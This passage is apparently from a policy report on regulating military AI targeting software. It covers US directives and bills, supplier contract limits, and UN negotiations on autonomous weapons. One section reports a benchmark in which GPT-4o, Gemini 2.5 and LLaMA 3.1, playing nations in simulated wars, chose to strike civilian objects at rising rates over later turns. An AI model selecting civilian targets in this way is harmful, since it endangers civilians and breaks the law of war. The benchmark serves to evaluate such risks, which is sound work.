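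Finally, an investigator should be able to reconstruct a decision months later. Because a register overwrites itself, the log has to keep a copy of the entry as it appeared on the day of the decision, along with the model version, the threshold, the underlying records, and what each reviewer opened, changed or refused. A simple test is to choose ten old strikes at random and ask an outside team to explain how each target got on the list. Just Security found that the Senate bills give little guidance on what records this would require. Logs can also do harm if officers fear that a recorded disagreement with the software will count against them, so an inquiry would have to examine approvals as critically as refusals.

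Testing and evaluation need funding. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose stationing data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, close to the people using the software. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would give much of the work to the Pentagon's operational test office. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

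### A benchmark of language models in simulated wars

Reviewers have few tools designed for testing language models. Drinkall (2025) built one in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 play nations in a simulated crisis. The models chose from a catalogue of actions over several turns, in 90 simulations set in three regions.

Drinkall counted how often the models targeted civilian objects and how often they targeted "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall also measured the average and the highest number of simulated civilian casualties that a model accepted, drawing on the casualty cut-off values that American commanders once used.

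All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and a casualty value of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so testing each model with a single question could have missed much of the problem.

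These numbers do not predict how a military system would behave. Drinkall tested off-the-shelf models, and newer ones have since overtaken all of them. Drinkall also does not claim that the scenarios had objectively correct answers. In addition, the models were choosing what to attack, whereas most errors in a register come from misidentifying things. For example, a model that would never choose to shell a grain store could still label one as an ammunition store.

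LLaMA 3.1 chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5 in the same kind of simulation, and Drinkall concludes that picking a model means picking a level of legal and moral risk. The Pentagon has already had to plan for replacing one supplier's model with another's in Maven. Running a benchmark like this one before and after a swap could show staff that their earlier review no longer applies.

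### American rules and the unpublished doctrine

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and the directive does not cover unarmed systems. A register that scores buildings and sends the results to a person therefore needs no approval under the directive.

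The borderline cases involve the "specific target groups" that a semi-autonomous weapon may engage once an operator has selected them. The directive's examples include a "particular formation of enemy tanks". Just Security's article on the Pentagon's definitions describes a hypothetical brigade that sends drones after a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks. It is harder still to say whether an officer who selects everyone above 0.75 in a register with one click has selected a target group. The directive's repeated use of "particular" suggests that she has not, because she has only chosen a rule that the software uses to pick people. But the directive does not define how tightly bounded a group must be.

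Some of this vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of human judgement depends on the situation, so the policy should not set a single level.

The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon reportedly approved in April 2026 matters more for registers, because doctrine sets out how staff find and process targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a company blog post, quotes the change as covering "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that nobody can now assume a human always pulls the trigger. The phrase doesn't establish that, because an "action" could be as limited as sending a drone to look again. The doctrine is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which actions it includes.

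In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfighting. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, ending in September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions more than a complete rewrite, and that the update should cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, which do not fit the present categories. The memorandum lets the Pentagon write the rules for its own software, which Congress has been trying to change.

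### What Congress has proposed

The House provision would require the Pentagon to extend its policy, including Directive 3000.09, to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. It names operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and "weaponeering", which means choosing a weapon and how to use it. A register that nominates targets would clearly be covered, as would software that matches munitions to targets. A marker that changes a patrol's route might or might not count as operational planning.

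The policy would need categories of risk, approval rules, ways for operators to override the system, audit trails, testing, and regular reviews of approved systems. The Pentagon would have a year to write it and would report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032. But the text sets no error rate or minimum review time. Its requirements are to be "appropriate" and "operationally responsive", so the Pentagon would decide how strict they are. Current operations would not have to stop in the meantime.

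In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the proposal a "big change". He said that planning by a large staff has built-in checks because people with different expertise have to agree, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that such software "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that restrictions would stay in place after the tools had improved. Periodic review could address that concern if it can loosen rules as well as tighten them.

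The Senate committee's text is more detailed about weapons. It would require that operators be able to supervise the use of force and intervene or end it, and that systems record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, train people to question and override AI outputs, and log failures and near misses in an incident repository. The text also bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and drops the waiver in Slotkin's bill. But the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

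Unlike the House provision, the Senate proposals have a gap in the stages where a register is used most. Just Security notes that they concentrate on the final decision to use force and cover target development, nomination and pattern-of-life analysis in much less detail. None systematically requires an assessment of likely civilian harm before forces adopt an AI system, and none addresses the pace of strikes. Airwars counted 17,000 targets struck in Iran over 40 days, an average of 425 a day.

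Nuclear weapons policy shows that a rule can also cover the work that informs a decision. The Senate text would forbid AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". An existing White House policy, which DiNapoli cites, requires a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision and for those that carry it out. A similar rule for conventional strikes would keep humans involved in building the target file as well as approving it.

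Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the two bills partly as an attempt to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Congress had already begun to do so in the previous year's defence act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that act required the creation of a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses.

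The House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported, and the full House passed the bill on 22 July. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. Their announcement does not mention the section on targeting software, so it is unclear whether that section survived. Such compromise bills usually pass in December or January and then go to the president.

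### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation, heard evidence on military AI on 16 September 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance, and none from the Pentagon or a supplier.

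Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Some of the organisations had taken firmer positions elsewhere. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI for now. Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, had told a journalist that operators get very little time to review each target.

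A legislator could accept both that a signature is a weak safeguard and that badly written rules would keep out a tool that finds schools on a target list. Both points favour rules based on test results over a rule that only requires a signature. Until those results are available, Human Rights Watch would have armies wait, whereas Bender would let them use the tools under supervision and adjust the rules as they learn.

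### Who signs off in Britain and NATO

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, and military lawyers carry out the weapons reviews required by Article 36. Britain's general rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936. The November 2024 version uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. These rules cover AI throughout defence, so they apply to a register even if nobody considers it a weapon. They require the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

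| | Who approves the software | Who approves the strike |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Senior Pentagon officials for certain autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 requires no such approval for a register | A commander with authority under the rules of engagement |
| United Kingdom | Lawyers review weapons, and defence organisations assess AI under their own senior officers | A commander, within limits that ministers set |
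| NATO | Each member reviews what its own forces adopt | A NATO commander, within target categories that the member states' council approves |

NATO's procedure covers targets in detail but has no equivalent of Article 36, because the treaty binds states and the alliance is not a party. If a British officer at a NATO headquarters works with a register that the alliance bought, it is unclear whether Britain has "adopted" the software and must review it.

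Suppose that in a joint operation an American register nominates the warehouse, a NATO commander approves the strike, and British guns are the nearest. Britain can refuse to take part through its "red card holder" in the coalition headquarters, but that officer can judge only what is in the file. If the Americans have not shared the register's error rates, British approval adds a legal check on the target but does not test the software that found it.

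### Limits set by suppliers

A company can also restrict how a military uses its product. A CNN report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, points out that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the targeting process. The company's contract may therefore contain the only specific restriction on that use.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how effective such a restriction is. Anthropic defended its ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons by arguing that current models were not reliable enough for them. A supplier can reasonably take this position, because it may know better than its customer where the product fails and would not want to sell it for a job it does badly.

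The Pentagon maintained that it should be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive an "ideological lunatic", but the Pentagon's position has a serious argument behind it. Voters can remove a government but have no such power over a company, and a commander can't rely on a tool if the supplier might object to its use in the middle of a war.

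A federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation. Even a complete victory would not have obliged the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and the military had other suppliers. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief said that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the Iran war. An analysis from Fudan University argues that buying from several companies weakens each one's ability to enforce its own policies.

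Google's reported contract is a compromise between the two positions. It allows "any lawful government purpose" but states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. Such a clause protects people only if someone can detect a breach and act on it, which is hard for a supplier whose model runs on a classified network.

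Even if strictly enforced, these limits would barely affect behavioural registers. Anthropic's terms excluded weapons that act without a person but did not exclude software that advises one. A register that scores the warehouse at 0.82 and waits 20 seconds for an officer to agree would not be a fully autonomous weapon under either company's terms. To cover such a register, a contract would have to set conditions on decision support, such as a minimum review time or a duty to report wrongful strikes to the supplier.

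## International negotiations on military AI

For more than a decade, governments have discussed weapons that act without a person. Their talks leave out most behavioural registers for much the same reason as the suppliers' contracts do. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols deal with particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states tasked a Group of Governmental Experts with formulating elements that a future instrument on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" might contain.

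The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A register that scores a warehouse at 0.82 for an officer to review does not fit this description, because it contains no weapon and nobody fires until the officer approves.

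The draft does not mention decision support, although several of its measures would suit a register well. Under these measures, states should reduce automation bias, provide interfaces that people can understand, and review changes that significantly affect how a system identifies targets. If the review requirement had applied to the developer's software, it would have caught his lowering of the threshold. The draft's call for human judgement and control covers only weapons that can attack without anyone's approval, so it sets no standard for the person who approves a register's nominations.

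One practical reason for the narrow scope is that the experts needed three years to agree on a text about weapons alone. A text on everything that informs an attack would also have to cover maps, radars and weather forecasts.

### A system whose advice is almost always accepted

Under the experts' text, it makes no difference how often an officer approves the targets a system nominates. In September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair put on record that the text's description depends on what a system is capable of, not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Suppose an officer receives 1,000 nominations and approves 990 of them, most within seconds. If the guns cannot fire without her, the system lacks the capability the text describes, even though one could fairly say that the software is choosing the targets. The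 same would be true if she approved all 1,000.

Small changes to the arrangement could produce a different answer.

| How the army uses the register | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each target and accepts 99% | Probably not | The guns cannot fire without her |
| The guns fire after 20 seconds unless she objects | Probably | The system can attack without anyone acting |
| She releases drones against "every building above 0.75" | Probably | She chose a category, and the system picks the buildings |
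| She accepts a list of 12 buildings and releases drones against those | Probably not | A person has formally determined the targets |

The chair's reading would also cover a system whose automatic mode the army leaves switched off, because the system would still be capable of attacking on its own. This reading would seem to cover a Patriot battery even when the operator is using the manual mode.

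The last row depends on an exception for a specific target, or group of targets, that a person has determined. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), another automatic transcript, records that states disagreed about this exception. Ireland called it a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the system operates. Stale register entries pose the same problem. Bangladesh argued that people should determine the specific targets and not just a category, which would rule out control by threshold alone.

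The chair said that the personnel involved must have determined the targets themselves. An officer who accepts 12 entries without opening any of them has arguably not done so, and a lawyer could therefore argue that the rules cover the drones. But this argument works only for weapons that could otherwise attack by themselves. The text does not cover the register when it is used with crewed guns, however high the approval rate.

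### The November 2026 review conference

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026 and recommended that the treaty's review conference endorse it. To reach agreement, the chair had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. In another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because they considered it treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. France and Portugal reminded the others that they were not negotiating a treaty.

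The main question in November was whether to start negotiating an agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states supported using the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, 66 of these states belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That is just over half of its 128 members, enough to win a simple majority vote. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

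Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed over the five days. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Supporters then made concessions to win over Russia and the United States, and the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the last day, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

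The conference therefore gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST, a legal news service, states will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay bans on autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* may overstate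 support for a treaty, since JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". This has some merit, because the group must now produce an instrument, while its previous mandate was only to formulate *elements* of one. But two more years of drafting could still produce a non-binding text, and any member can block even that.

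Neither JURIST nor Løvold reports any wording on decision support in the new mandate. The instrument's content is not yet settled, so a state could propose adding decision support, but a single objection would keep it out. Some participants already speak more broadly than the experts' text does. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, counted "AI in the targeting cycle" as autonomous weapons technology. On 24 November, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control. That phrase covers a register as a technology, and arguably covers using one to choose targets as a method.

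Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, negotiating a separate treaty after talks in the convention had produced only restrictions. The United States and Russia never joined it. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could have clear rules but still leave out two of the states whose conduct matters most.

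### Wider talks on military AI

Other forums cover much more than autonomous weapons, but none of them makes binding rules.

| Forum | What it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons | Undecided, though a protocol would bind the states that accept it |
| UN exchanges of June 2026 | Military AI in general | No |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits | Military AI in general | No |
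| US-led political declaration | Military AI and autonomy, including decision support | No |

The UN General Assembly called for the informal exchanges in resolution 80/58, and they brought governments and outside organisations together in Geneva. They were separate from the convention and had no power to adopt a treaty. Human Rights Watch focused its briefing for the meeting on AI that supports decisions on the use of force, leaving autonomous weapons to the other talks. In a companion resolution on autonomous weapons, 80/57, the General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with IHL. That principle is already law, although the resolution itself is not binding.

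The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on military AI in 2023. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action", which governments could endorse without taking on legal duties. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, even though it was voluntary. The United States and China did not sign it.

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and train users to resist automation bias. An army that applied all these measures to a behavioural register would avoid many of the errors described in earlier sections. However,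 the declaration is not legally binding, so it would give nobody a legal claim against an army that ignored them.

Human Rights Watch objects that the summits and declarations rely on abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure duties states already have. The criticism is fair when a government cites a pledge to be responsible instead of explaining how it verifies targets. But these texts at least apply to the software that armies are using to build target lists.

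### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

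The argument from existing law is, if anything, stronger for registers. An officer breaks the law by shelling a grain store without first taking feasible steps to check it, whether the suggestion came from software, an informant or a map. General rules also remain useful as technology changes, whereas a treaty written in 2024 about scores like Lavender's might have done little to regulate an AI agent that selects which evidence an officer sees.

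But general rules don't settle much of what an army needs to know before using a register. States disagree about how much doubt permits an attack and whether a register needs a weapons review, and no treaty specifies what a strike log must contain. Austria warned the same meeting that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law. If existing law requires careful verification, a law-abiding state should lose little by agreeing to write down what that means for software, but it may fear that the written rule will be stricter than its own interpretation. Before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standards and that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, which suggests that this fear is real.

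Supporters of binding rules see a risk in waiting. Bangladesh told the expert group that states limit weapons when this serves their own security, and that technology could overtake what they have agreed. The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under these rules, an autonomous weapon could not attack the warehouse, which would be a military objective only because of what someone stores there, but a register could still nominate it as a target.

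Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have safeguards in place, including limits on speed and scale that keep a system within its users' cognitive capacities. This would close that gap. As worded, the moratorium would prohibit using AI to search for new suspects, but arguably not a program that only checks an existing target list for schools.

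It is difficult to define what such a treaty would forbid and to check compliance. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but an army can use the same register for harmless and lethal purposes on the same day. Human Rights Watch itself warns against treating AI as a single weapon that states can define and regulate in isolation. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could also encourage armies to evade it by adding an officer who approves everything.

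These objections are strong against a ban on a type of software but weaker against a rule on conduct, such as one that nobody may attack a person on the basis of a score alone. Investigators could check whether a single strike broke that rule without inspecting every database, if the army had kept its records.

A middle position is that decision support needs its own guidance. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for governments: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these, and recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed.

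The main reason for separate guidance on registers is that they need different safeguards from autonomous weapons. An army can limit where an autonomous weapon operates, for how long and against what targets, and can fit it with an off switch. These measures do little for a register, whose users need to be able to challenge, correct or disregard its entries. Guidance could recommend that every entry show the date of its newest evidence and that armies measure errors separately for each district. It could also take up Human Rights Watch's proposal for common good practices on testing and legal review.

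An army in a hurry could ignore such guidance, and governments could present new talks as progress while changing nothing. Separate rules for weapons and decision support would also give an army a reason to describe each system as whichever type had the lighter rules, which would be fairly easy with a system like the Patriot.

Non-binding guidance can acquire some legal force by influencing what counts as a "feasible" check under Additional Protocol I. If most armed forces agreed that staff can practicably check the age of a satellite image before a planned strike, a commander who skipped the check would struggle to argue that it was infeasible, even if her government had never accepted a treaty on AI.
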